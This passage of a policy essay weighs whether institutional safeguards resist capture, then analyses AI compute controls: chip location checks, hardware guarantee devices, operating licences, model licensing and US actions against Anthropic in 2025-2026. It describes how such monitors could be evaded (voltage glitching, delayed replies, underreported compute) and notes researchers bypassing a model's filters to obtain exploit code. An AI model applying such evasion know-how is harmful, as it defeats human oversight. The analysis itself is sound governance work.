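After a failed coup in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) in 1962, parliament passed special laws, some of them retroactive, to ensure that the accused officers went to prison. The Privy Council in London, still Ceylon's highest court of appeal, quashed the convictions in December 1965 because parliament had usurped the role of the courts, and the men went free. Ceylon abolished appeals to the Privy Council in 1971, which ended this outside check on parliament.

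Singapore did much the same. Its courts had convicted J. B. Jeyaretnam, an opposition leader, over his party's accounts and then disbarred him. In 1988 the Privy Council reinstated him as a lawyer and said he had suffered a grievous injustice. The next year Singapore's government, which held nearly every seat in parliament, restricted appeals to the Privy Council, and in 1994 it ended them. The government also refused to pardon Jeyaretnam, so he could not return to parliament for several years.

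Jamaica found it harder to leave the Privy Council. In 2004 its parliament voted by simple majority to replace the Privy Council with the new Caribbean Court of Justice. The Privy Council struck the legislation down the following year because Jamaica's constitution protected the country's own senior judges against a simple majority, and the new court would have had no such protection. As with the Public Protector, the voting threshold gave the opposition an effective veto, since the ruling party could not get the larger majority it needed without opposition votes.

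Governments wanted to leave the Privy Council for reasons other than a wish to abuse power. In 1993 it ruled that hanging prisoners after more than five years on death row would normally be inhuman, which angered voters and ministers across the Caribbean. Many people also objected to a former colonial power having the final say. Even so, voters in Grenada and in Antigua and Barbuda rejected the switch to the Caribbean court in 2018 referendums.

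Mauritius kept appeals to the Privy Council even after becoming a republic in 1992. In 2006 the Privy Council upheld a ruling against an amendment that denied bail to certain suspects, because parliament had not followed the procedure for so basic a change. But Mauritius's own Supreme Court had already ruled the same way, and power there has changed hands at several elections. Governments that expect to lose elections have reason to keep an outside court, so the fact that well-governed countries often keep one doesn't prove that the court made them well governed. Individual cases are better evidence. In Ceylon, the Privy Council freed people whom a government had gone to great lengths to convict.

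### Police and intelligence in West Germany

In 1933 Hermann Göring took over Prussia's political police, which had watched both Nazis and Communists under the Weimar Republic. He purged it, kept many of its career detectives and its files, and turned it into the Gestapo. The Gestapo could investigate people, arrest them and send them to camps without a court's approval.

The Western Allies wanted to make this harder to repeat. In April 1949 they told the Germans drafting a new constitution that the federal government could have an office to collect information on subversion, but only if the office had no police powers. The domestic intelligence service was founded in 1950 and still cannot arrest anyone. A ruler who wanted a new Gestapo would need to control both this service and the police, and most police officers work for the states rather than the federal government.

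The separation has been incomplete in practice. In 1963 the press revealed that the service, which had no legal power to tap telephones, had been getting the Allies to do it, and that it employed former members of the SS. Since 2007 police and intelligence agencies have shared a counterterrorism database. In 2013 the Constitutional Court struck down parts of the law behind it and held that they may exchange personal data only in exceptional cases. Agencies can therefore undo much of a separation by sharing data, even if they never merge, unless a court limits the sharing.

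No one knows whether the arrangement would stop a hostile successor. The West German governments that inherited it all accepted the constitution, and they faced strong oppositions and a free press. In East Germany, by contrast, a single agency, the Stasi, spied on people, arrested them and ran its own prisons. But East Germany was a dictatorship with Soviet troops on its territory, and its ruling party could have ordered two agencies to cooperate as easily as it ran one.

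### Records that are not there

An institution can keep a record from its next controller by never making it. The Netherlands, by contrast, had an unusually complete population register before the Second World War, which included people's religion. When Germany occupied the country in 1940, it gained both the register and the help of Jacob Lentz, the official in charge of it, who designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. In 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register, and nearly all did, partly because officials could check their answers against the existing files.

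About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with about 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France. French censuses had not asked about religion since 1872, and Belgium's population registers didn't record it. The three countries also differed in many other ways, so the death rates don't prove how much the registers mattered, though people often cite them as proof.

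A civilian occupation government with close ties to the SS ran the Netherlands, while the German army ran Belgium and northern France. Until November 1942, Jews in France could flee to an unoccupied zone, and some went on to Spain or Switzerland. The Vichy government handed over foreign Jews more readily than French citizens. Most Jews in Belgium were recent immigrants, who may have trusted officials less. In the Netherlands, deportations continued with few interruptions before a large network of hiding places existed. The historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller compared the three countries and attributed much of the difference to how independently the German police could organise the deportations.

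Two other facts count against giving the register most of the blame. The Germans ordered Jews to register in Belgium and France too, and in Paris the police built a large card index from the results. The sociologist Marnix Croes has also shown that survival rates within the Netherlands varied widely between municipalities that all used the same system. The register probably made the persecution faster and hiding more dangerous, but a comparison of three countries can't show how many deaths it caused.

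Later attempts to destroy the records led to deaths and came too late for most people. In March 1943, after about half of the eventual deportations had taken place, a resistance group set fire to the Amsterdam registry. The fire destroyed roughly 15 percent of the cards, and the Germans executed twelve of those involved. In April 1944, British aircraft bombed the central index in The Hague at the request of the Dutch resistance, killing about sixty people. By then the Germans had carried out most of the deportations.

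The Afghan records fit this pattern. The five judges who hid their profession protected themselves in advance, without harming anyone else. If the Americans did remove the payroll servers, somebody had to remember to do it during a collapse. Nobody managed to recover every handheld scanner. Scattering records among many devices or offices makes it harder for a successor to get all of them, but also harder for the original owner to destroy them.

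A missing record can protect people even when no opposition is left, unlike safeguards that rely on judges or voters. It only delays a successor, though, because one with enough staff can collect the information again. A delay may be enough if the danger is greatest in the first months, as it was for former soldiers in Kabul. But a state that never collects the information loses the benefits of having it. The Afghan payroll system, for example, existed partly to stop commanders from drawing wages for nonexistent soldiers.

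### Ranking the evidence

These cases refute the fourth premise if it means that safeguards never work, but not if it means that they can't be relied on against a ruler with a secure supermajority. Most of the safeguards that held worked by reducing the number of opponents needed to block a change, and a ruler with few opponents could usually get past them.

The evidence is strongest for protecting officials from removal. South Africa's institutions faced the same president in the same decade, and the seat count shows where a two-thirds rule was decisive. The evidence that the choice of appointer matters is nearly as strong, mainly because of the tax service. A fixed term alone did not protect the prosecutors.

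I would rank appeal to an outside court next. The rulings in Ceylon and Singapore went against governments that badly wanted to win, but later events in both countries show that the protection does not last long if a government can easily leave the court's jurisdiction. I would put outside courts only slightly above missing records, which are a more dependable protection. The best-known evidence that missing records protect people is the Dutch death rate, which has too many other possible causes.

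Divided power ranks fourth because India's courts and states failed their hardest test and succeeded later, when coalition politics also favored that outcome. Botswana's assemblies rank fifth because the case for them rests mostly on a comparison with one other country and a mechanism that nobody has described in much detail. West Germany's separation of police and intelligence ranks last because no ruler has yet tried and failed to reunite the two, though it may well be a good design.

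## What compute controls, licences and monitoring give their holder

Jacob Zuma's allies gained a great deal from controlling South Africa's tax service, far more than they would have gained from controlling its weather service. The argument's third premise is that AI controls, like the tax service, are useful to whoever holds them. We can test this by supposing that the holder's aims have changed and asking what each control would let that holder do.

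### Why compute can be governed

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the founding account of compute governance, which Heim and colleagues' article summarises. It names four properties that make chips a convenient means of control: compute is detectable, excludable (whoever has a chip can keep others from using it) and quantifiable, and its supply is concentrated. It cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. The paper contrasts chips with algorithms such as RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Among suppliers, TSMC makes the majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the data-centre chip design market.

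These properties give a government three capacities. Visibility lets it find out who is developing advanced AI, for example from a registry of chips or from the reports of cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Allocation lets it decide who gets compute, and so speed up some projects and hold back others. Enforcement lets it punish violations, or prevent them by building limits into the chips. All three would serve other ends equally well. A registry that helps a safety agency find a secret training run would also help a later government find the laboratories that worked with its critics, and a government could use its power to steer compute towards medical research to favour a friend's company instead. Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" to mean any authority that can make rules, adding only that it should ideally be legitimate.

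Chip controls become less effective at restricting any given AI ability as technology improves, but the most advanced models need more and more compute. A government that inherited the controls after eight years might therefore be unable to restrict the kind of model its predecessor worried about, but still be able to decide who builds the newest ones.

### Controls that already work

Many proposals for governing compute describe equipment that nobody has built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. Monitoring is the furthest along. Cloud companies' billing systems already record which chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much power they draw. Software can use such data to distinguish AI training from other work with 95 percent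 accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested this software on customers trying to hide what they are doing.

Even with 95 percent accuracy, most flags can be wrong when training runs are rare. Suppose that 100 of a cloud company's 10,000 jobs are AI training and that the software is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job. It flags 95 of the training runs and 495 of the other jobs, so more than four-fifths of its flags are wrong. An honest regulator would treat this as a nuisance, but a hostile one might welcome it, because every wrong flag is an excuse to demand a customer's records.

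On-chip meters that would count the operations a chip performs still need research. Nvidia's H100 chip already has similar counters, but they were designed for debugging, and a determined owner could defeat them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop proper meters, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If Congress ordered them in early 2027 and work began at once, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. The president who signed the law would have left office by January 2029, so a later president would almost certainly inherit this kind of control.

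For now, then, a new government would inherit the ability to watch but not to switch things off. Its view would also be incomplete. Ansari points out that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. A company that distrusted a later government could report less than the truth, as the Afghan judges did when they registered for their identity cards.

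### Chip tracking in American law

The purpose of the Chip Security Act is clearly recorded. *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), which announced the committee's vote, quoted the chairman, Brian Mast, as wanting confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military. Anyone who later accuses a government of repurposing the act can cite that statement. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add the act and two other measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill.

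*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga drafted in June for the House's defence bill, would let the Commerce Secretary keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. The Secretary could require anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards such a chip to supply the information. The Secretary could also choose different security mechanisms for different regions or companies, based on "foreign policy objectives" as well as the risk of smuggling. A later Secretary could therefore demand constant location signals from companies in a country that had displeased the president, while accepting a periodic letter of assurance from companies elsewhere.

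The location signal is the strictest option in the act, as Newsroom America notes. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer without stealing the secret key that identifies it. This check shows roughly which country a chip is in, but adding servers closer to the chips could make it much more precise without new hardware in the chips. A reply within a tenth of a millisecond would place the chip within 15 kilometres of the server.

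Huizenga lists things that the measure does not do, such as requiring a kill switch or applying to chips inside the United States. It states that nothing in the measure may be read to "direct the Secretary to" do these things, which on its face does not forbid the Secretary from doing them. This hardly matters for chips inside the country, because the main power covers only exported ones. It matters more for kill switches, because the Secretary could require "enhanced" mechanisms after two years. That requirement would follow a study of any method that the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, which could include a kill switch. A court might still read the list as a prohibition, but the measure also applies sections of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that exempt export decisions from most of the usual court review.

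Chip tracking is a fairly weak tool against domestic opponents, since it doesn't show what a chip computes and covers only chips that have left the country. It would give a later government more leverage over customers abroad, including American companies with data centres there. Rehman complains that inspections need only be "periodic", so a smuggler who knew the schedule could move the evidence first. Anyone hiding something from that government could do the same.

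### A device that watches the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British government research agency ARIA, describes a more ambitious proposal that puts the checking equipment right next to the chip. This is meant to let rival countries prove claims about their AI projects to each other without handing over secrets.

The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a detection system wipes the secret keys inside and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

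The enclosure also contains a second, smaller computer, called a guarantee processor. All instructions and data going to the AI chip pass through it, and it can encrypt and sign what comes out. It attaches a signed receipt to each result, recording how much computation went into it. Suppose three chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 units of computation to a model. Their guarantee processors can add these up to 9 and issue a signed statement that the model took fewer than 10 units, without disclosing the exact figure or anything else about the model.

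The guarantee processor's firmware, the low-level code that runs on it, determines what the processor checks and whether it can block anything. The processor accepts new firmware only with a valid cryptographic signature. To keep owners from avoiding updates, the device could stop the chip from working unless they install one about every three months. Whoever can sign the firmware therefore controls the device, so the choice of signatories matters as much as the engineering.

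The protection has known weak points. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, the technical volume of the same project, explain that attackers have got past signature checks on other devices by disturbing the voltage at the moment of the check. They also estimate that new chips with the device built in would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

### Proof, rules and permission

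Suppose all of this works, and a new government wants to punish an AI company that supports the opposition. The government's options depend on which of three modes the device is in.

In verification mode, the device produces signed claims, and the owner decides whether to share them. The government can demand proof that the company has followed a rule and prosecute it if it refuses, but the chips keep working in the meantime. Petrie and colleagues argue that verification alone gives states no coercive power they didn't already have. This is mostly right, but some laws are harmless only because nobody can enforce them. For example, a ban on training models with certain political texts would have little effect while a company had no way to prove what it had used. Once the company could easily prove this, refusing to do so would suggest it had broken the ban.

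With an embedded ruleset, the firmware blocks forbidden uses, such as training a model beyond a certain size or sending it to a machine without the device, so the company can't break a rule first and defend itself in court afterwards. The company still has some protection because the ruleset is normally the same for every chip, so a government that bans what its opponent does also bans it for its friends. But a careful drafter can get around this by choosing the right general limit. If the opponent needs 12 units of compute for its next model and a friendly company needs 8, a limit of 10 stops only the opponent. Petrie and colleagues concede that whoever sets the rules could exert great power over the chips at very little cost.

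An operating licence is a digitally signed permission that a chip needs to run at all or to perform certain tasks. It has to expire because an owner could block a shutdown message but couldn't forge a renewal without the authority's key. If licences last 90 days and their renewal dates are evenly spread, an authority that stops renewing a company's licences shuts down half of the company's chips within 45 days and the rest within 90. It can do this without changing a rule, affecting other licence holders or publishing a reason, and few lawsuits finish that quickly. District commissioners in Kenya had a similar power when they refused permits for opposition rallies, although people could still attend a rally without a permit.

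Verification gives a government the least scope for abuse, a ruleset gives it more, and a licence gives it the most, because each requires less cooperation than the last. To punish a company through verification, the government needs prosecutors and judges. To do so through a ruleset, it needs a general rule that its own supporters can live with. Under a licensing system, it only has to withhold the licence. A bad ruleset might still cause more harm in total, since it would apply to every user at once.

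The modes can also overlap. If a chip runs only after it has confirmed its location with a trusted server, whoever operates the server can shut down a particular chip by not replying to it. A location rule can therefore work as an operating licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting chips send their requests anonymously, but an authority could refuse to answer anonymous requests.

Licensing, the mode most open to abuse, may also be among the easiest to build. Petrie and Aarne say a relatively simple firmware change could make existing chips require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Licence checks could also be built into the hardware with little overhead. Ansari describes a design in which 10,000 tiny security blocks spread across a chip would each check the licence separately, together using no more than half a percent of an H100's transistors. Proving detailed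 claims without revealing secrets is a much harder research problem. A government that wanted some control quickly might therefore start with licences, and its successor would inherit them.

A partial remedy is a baseline ruleset, a list of computations that the chip will always perform, even after its licence expires. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. It could cover small groups of chips, for example, or particular models that authorities have declared safe. But no update could be allowed to remove these rights, so nobody could reliably fix a mistake in the list.

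### Permission to release a model

Model licensing gives its holder power over what companies sell rather than the machines they use, and the important choice is whether licences depend on published criteria or an official's discretion. If a law entitled any model to a licence for scoring below a fixed limit on a published test of how much it helps people make weapons, a new government could not refuse a licence because it disliked the model's political answers. Under the SAFE draft, by contrast, the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, so a hostile Secretary would need much less justification to block one.

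The power to delay a licence may be nearly as useful to an official as the power to refuse it. If a developer expects its new model to stay ahead of competitors for six months, a four-month delay removes two-thirds of that lead, even if the licence is eventually granted. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, so an official could make this clear to each of them without ever refusing an application.

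One weakness of published criteria is that a fixed number can extend the holder's reach without anyone changing it. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The compute used for the most advanced systems has doubled roughly every six months, according to Ansari. If that continues, the largest model in three years will use 64 times as much compute as the largest model today, and many more companies will be above a limit that only today's largest model reaches. A legislature that voted to oversee two or three companies could end up with an office that licenses much of an industry.

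*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that American policy has set compute limits without defining the harm they are meant to prevent. Officials can then change the limits for industrial or diplomatic reasons and still justify them as security measures, because without a defined purpose nobody can show that the new limits fail. The paper proposes defining "AI weaponization" in law by intent and capability, and measuring capability with regularly updated tests.

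That would give a court something to check a decision against, which is an improvement. But the definition includes "psychological harm", which covers such things as systems that can generate targeted propaganda. A later government that wanted to silence its critics would find that phrase useful. India's sedition law punished "disaffection", and police kept using it against protesters long after the Supreme Court had narrowed its meaning. Criteria restrain a later holder only if they are narrow enough for an ordinary judge to see when an official has stretched them.

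### What monitors collect

A monitor can collect full records or only an answer to a question. Petrie and colleagues describe both extremes. A developer could share detailed logs of a training run, including copies of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Or its chips could issue a single signed statement that they have complied with a certain ruleset up to a certain date.

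Full records would be very useful to a successor. Anyone with a model's weights can run the model. Sastry and colleagues warn that information collected by regulators could leak to a company's competitors or to rival countries. A government could also leak it deliberately to help a favoured company. Cloud companies' records show who their customers are and what those customers buy. As with the Dutch population register, promises made by the officials who collected the records do not bind whoever later controls the records.

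A yes-or-no signal leaves much less information behind, but a holder who can keep changing the question can still learn almost anything. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. The holder could ask whether a company has trained a model on Arabic text, then whether it has done so since the election. Limiting the signal to a fixed question about a fixed rule is a much better safeguard than keeping each answer short.

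An inspector who receives only a yes can't investigate a danger that nobody thought to ask about. Some claims, such as that a model is safe, are also too vague for a device to check. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting an inspector read the logs in a controlled room and leave with only what they can remember. This protects the records from a later government as long as that government follows the same procedure.

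### Chips and uranium

Supporters of chip controls often compare chips to uranium, a case that Sastry and colleagues set out in an appendix. Enriching uranium and training an advanced model are both slow and expensive, and both depend on something that is hard to make and easy to measure. Governments have tracked nuclear material for decades with serial numbers, inspections and export controls. North Korea still built nuclear weapons, but few countries have, and no terrorist group has. Chips may even be easier to control at the source. Each type of equipment that the main nuclear export group covers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company.

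They also explain where the comparison fails. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards can't detect them with the instruments they use for uranium. And someone who steals a bomb design still needs the uranium, while someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train it.

A different objection bears more directly on capture. Uranium in quantity has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can follow the fuel to the power station and stop there, because the people who use the electricity can't turn it back into uranium. The same AI chip, however, can translate a letter, model a protein or write propaganda. To allow some of these uses and forbid others, an authority has to examine the computation or the person who ordered it, which is like putting an inspector in every home to check what people do with their electricity. Even that may not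 be enough. Petrie and colleagues note that a device can't determine whether someone who searches a program for security flaws wants to repair them or exploit them.

Sastry and colleagues grant that enriched uranium has a narrower range of uses than computer chips. They would limit the controls to industrial-scale AI chips, leaving out phones and laptops. In 2022 these AI chips made up less than one percent of advanced chips and roughly one in 400,000 chips of any kind. But those figures understate how much activity the controls could reach, because a single data centre can run a model for a huge number of people. A control on very large training runs would directly affect a few companies, while requiring a licence for all work on those chips would affect everyone who relied on them.

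The uranium comparison therefore works well for counting chips and checking which country they are in, which an authority can do without knowing what anyone computes. It fails for controls over how chips are used, which a successor would most want. Even controls over use would not give a successor control over all AI. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's armed forces run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on modest hardware that chip controls barely affect.

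### Possible reuses

The third premise is strongest for operating licences, discretionary model licences and full records, which a new holder could immediately use against a chosen target. It is weakest for location checks and a compliance signal with a fixed question. Most of the limits in the table exist only if someone wrote or built them in before the handover.

| Control | Intended use | Possible reuse | What limits the reuse |
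|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks on exported chips | Detecting smuggling to China | Burdening companies in countries that are out of favour | No power over chips at home; no information about what a chip computes |
| Registry of chips and users | Tracing missing chips | Choosing whom to pressure or cut off | Gaps and errors in the entries |
| Cloud companies' reports | Finding large training runs | Investigating critics and their suppliers | High reporting thresholds; reliance on self-reported figures |
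| Device in verification mode | Proving a claim about how a developer used its chips | Demanding proof on new subjects | The owner can refuse, and the chips keep working |
| Embedded ruleset | Blocking dangerous training | Blocking what opponents do | The same rule binds the holder's friends |
| Operating licence | Stopping a user who breaks the rules | Shutting down an opponent's chips | A baseline of uses that never need a licence |
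| Model licence with published criteria | Keeping dangerous models off the market | Rewriting or stretching the criteria | Changes are public and apply to every applicant |
| Model licence at an official's discretion | Keeping dangerous models off the market | Delaying or refusing companies that will not cooperate | Court review, where the law allows it |
| Yes-or-no compliance signal | Confirming that a developer follows a rule | Asking new questions | A question that the holder can't change alone |
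| Full records | Investigating accidents and violations | Copying models, leaking secrets, identifying customers | Early deletion and strict limits on access |

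## AI controls that changed purpose between 2023 and 2026

The most drastic use of an AI control so far needed no special hardware. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary sent a letter under a 2018 export law to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Within hours Anthropic had switched off its two newest models for every customer worldwide.

Congress wrote that law to control what American companies send abroad. Since 2023 American governments have found new purposes for several such powers, sometimes for respectable reasons. A new purpose is capture by a successor only if a new controller introduced it for its own advantage. Most of the cases meet part of that definition, and it is disputed whether any meets all of it.

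### From safety institute to standards centre

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. That week his Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute's original purposes, according to the department's announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), were to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers a place to evaluate new risks. It would work with academics, civil society and allied governments.

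Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, but he kept the institute. Congress had never written it into law, so the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, could redirect it with an announcement. In June 2025 he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) quotes his complaint that officials had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations". CAISI continued to test models, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also became responsible for opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Those governments may include some of the allies that the old institute meant to work with.

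The Trump administration then expanded the testing arrangements it had inherited. The old institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

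The institute's controller and purpose both changed, though its purpose changed less than its name, because Biden's institute was also responsible for security. It is hard to call this capture. Lutnick openly directed the change after the handover, but Trump had promised lighter regulation and was carrying out his programme. Nobody has shown that he or his party gained anything else from it. The case does support the premise that new controllers keep what they inherit, since Trump kept the institute even after revoking the order it was set up to serve.

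### Charging for permission to sell chips

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow China's military modernisation. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export one of these, the H20. That August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would get their licences and pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected at least 15 percent, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it.

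Lawyers raised two objections. The constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour charge on exported goods because it was a tax rather than a fee for services. The 2018 export law also bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application. But Nvidia and AMD, the companies best placed to sue, wanted the licences.

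The government later changed the form of the charge. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering such sales case by case and required the chips to be tested in the United States before they went to China. Trump also imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the country. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so those bound for China would incur the duty when they arrived for testing. An import duty is easier to defend than an export tax, although these chips enter the country only because the government requires the tests to be done there.

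Like Ghana's cocoa board, the government could take a share of each sale without asking the legislature for a tax. The charge also gives the government a reason to approve sales it might otherwise refuse, which weakens the controls' original purpose. Officials also argued that Chinese companies that buy American chips will stay dependent on them and have less reason to build their own. That may be right, but a government could allow the sales for that reason without charging anything.

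Trump inherited the chip controls and gave them a second purpose, raising revenue. The money was due to the Treasury, and there is no evidence that it reached his supporters, whereas Ghana's farm loans did reach Nkrumah's. This is capture only if extra revenue for a government's programme counts as the controller's own advantage. It probably shouldn't, because almost any tax would then count as capture.

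### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon can exclude suppliers that pose a supply-chain risk, which defence procurement law describes as the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a military system, for example by hiding a harmful function in a component. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) explains that the Pentagon had demanded the use of Claude for all lawful purposes, and that Anthropic had refused to allow fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive the designation publicly.

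The government had reason to worry that an AI developer could change its model's behavior in the middle of a military operation and so decide which orders the software would follow. The Pentagon could have dealt with this by buying from another company, but the designation went further and marked Anthropic as a danger.

Anthropic sued, and courts have ruled in opposite ways on two designations made under different laws. A federal judge first blocked enforcement, finding that the measures appeared designed to punish the company. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its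 own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

This case is the strongest candidate for capture by a successor. Congress passed the procurement laws before Trump returned to office, his administration used them against an American company over the terms of a contract, and one court has found that it did so to punish a critic. The appeals court's decision is the main evidence against this interpretation. Its reasoning may matter more than its result. Every developer can influence its own models, so a later Defense Secretary could use the same argument against any AI company that refused a contract term.

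### The order of 2 June and the letter of 12 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a model called Mythos had a breakthrough ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Trump responded on 2 June with an order on AI and cybersecurity, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are "covered frontier models" by testing their hacking ability against a classified benchmark. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

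CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble tasks in the Biden order that Trump revoked. It also describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack. In under three years, the power to decide which models need special attention moved towards an intelligence agency that keeps its threshold secret.

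On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either version, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

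The Commerce Department calls this kind of notice an "is-informed" letter. It privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something that previously required none. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

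The letter also worked faster than a 90-day operating licence, which could leave a chip running for weeks. Few people had to agree to it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that nobody had to consult them about the letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both versions.

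### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Both grounds apply only if Anthropic was exporting something.

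Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that Anthropic had released its technology to the user. The department itself had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export if the underlying technology was not transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

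The government's best reply is that access to a model could pass on much of what makes it valuable through distillation, in which a rival asks the model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But ordinary software poses a similar problem, because engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. Under the regulations, giving that version to a foreigner in the United States still does not count as an export.

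The letter's reach is even harder to defend, because the military-intelligence rule covers a short list of countries and the letter covered every foreign national. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June because it had employees in Canada. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which may have removed the courts' reason to decide whether he had the power to impose them. Like Hong Kong's sedition law, the power he claimed remains available to a later government.

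In June 2026, the Trump administration used a law about sending technology abroad to recall a product at home. The law's purpose changed under the same controller, since Trump had been president for nearly 17 months. That is closer to function creep than to capture by a successor, unless the real aim was to punish Anthropic.

### The government's security case

Officials had a serious reason to act quickly. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with filters, so a way around the filters could have given anyone those abilities. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found such a method. They had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, nobody outside Anthropic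 could be sure what else the method could get Fable to do.

Even critics of the process accept that the security concerns may have been real. Five Democratic senators wrote in a letter on 3 August that the administration "may have been responding to real security concerns" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes Trump, concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Mayer Brown's lawyers, who doubt much of the legal reasoning, think public evidence supports the claim that the models could help foreign military intelligence.

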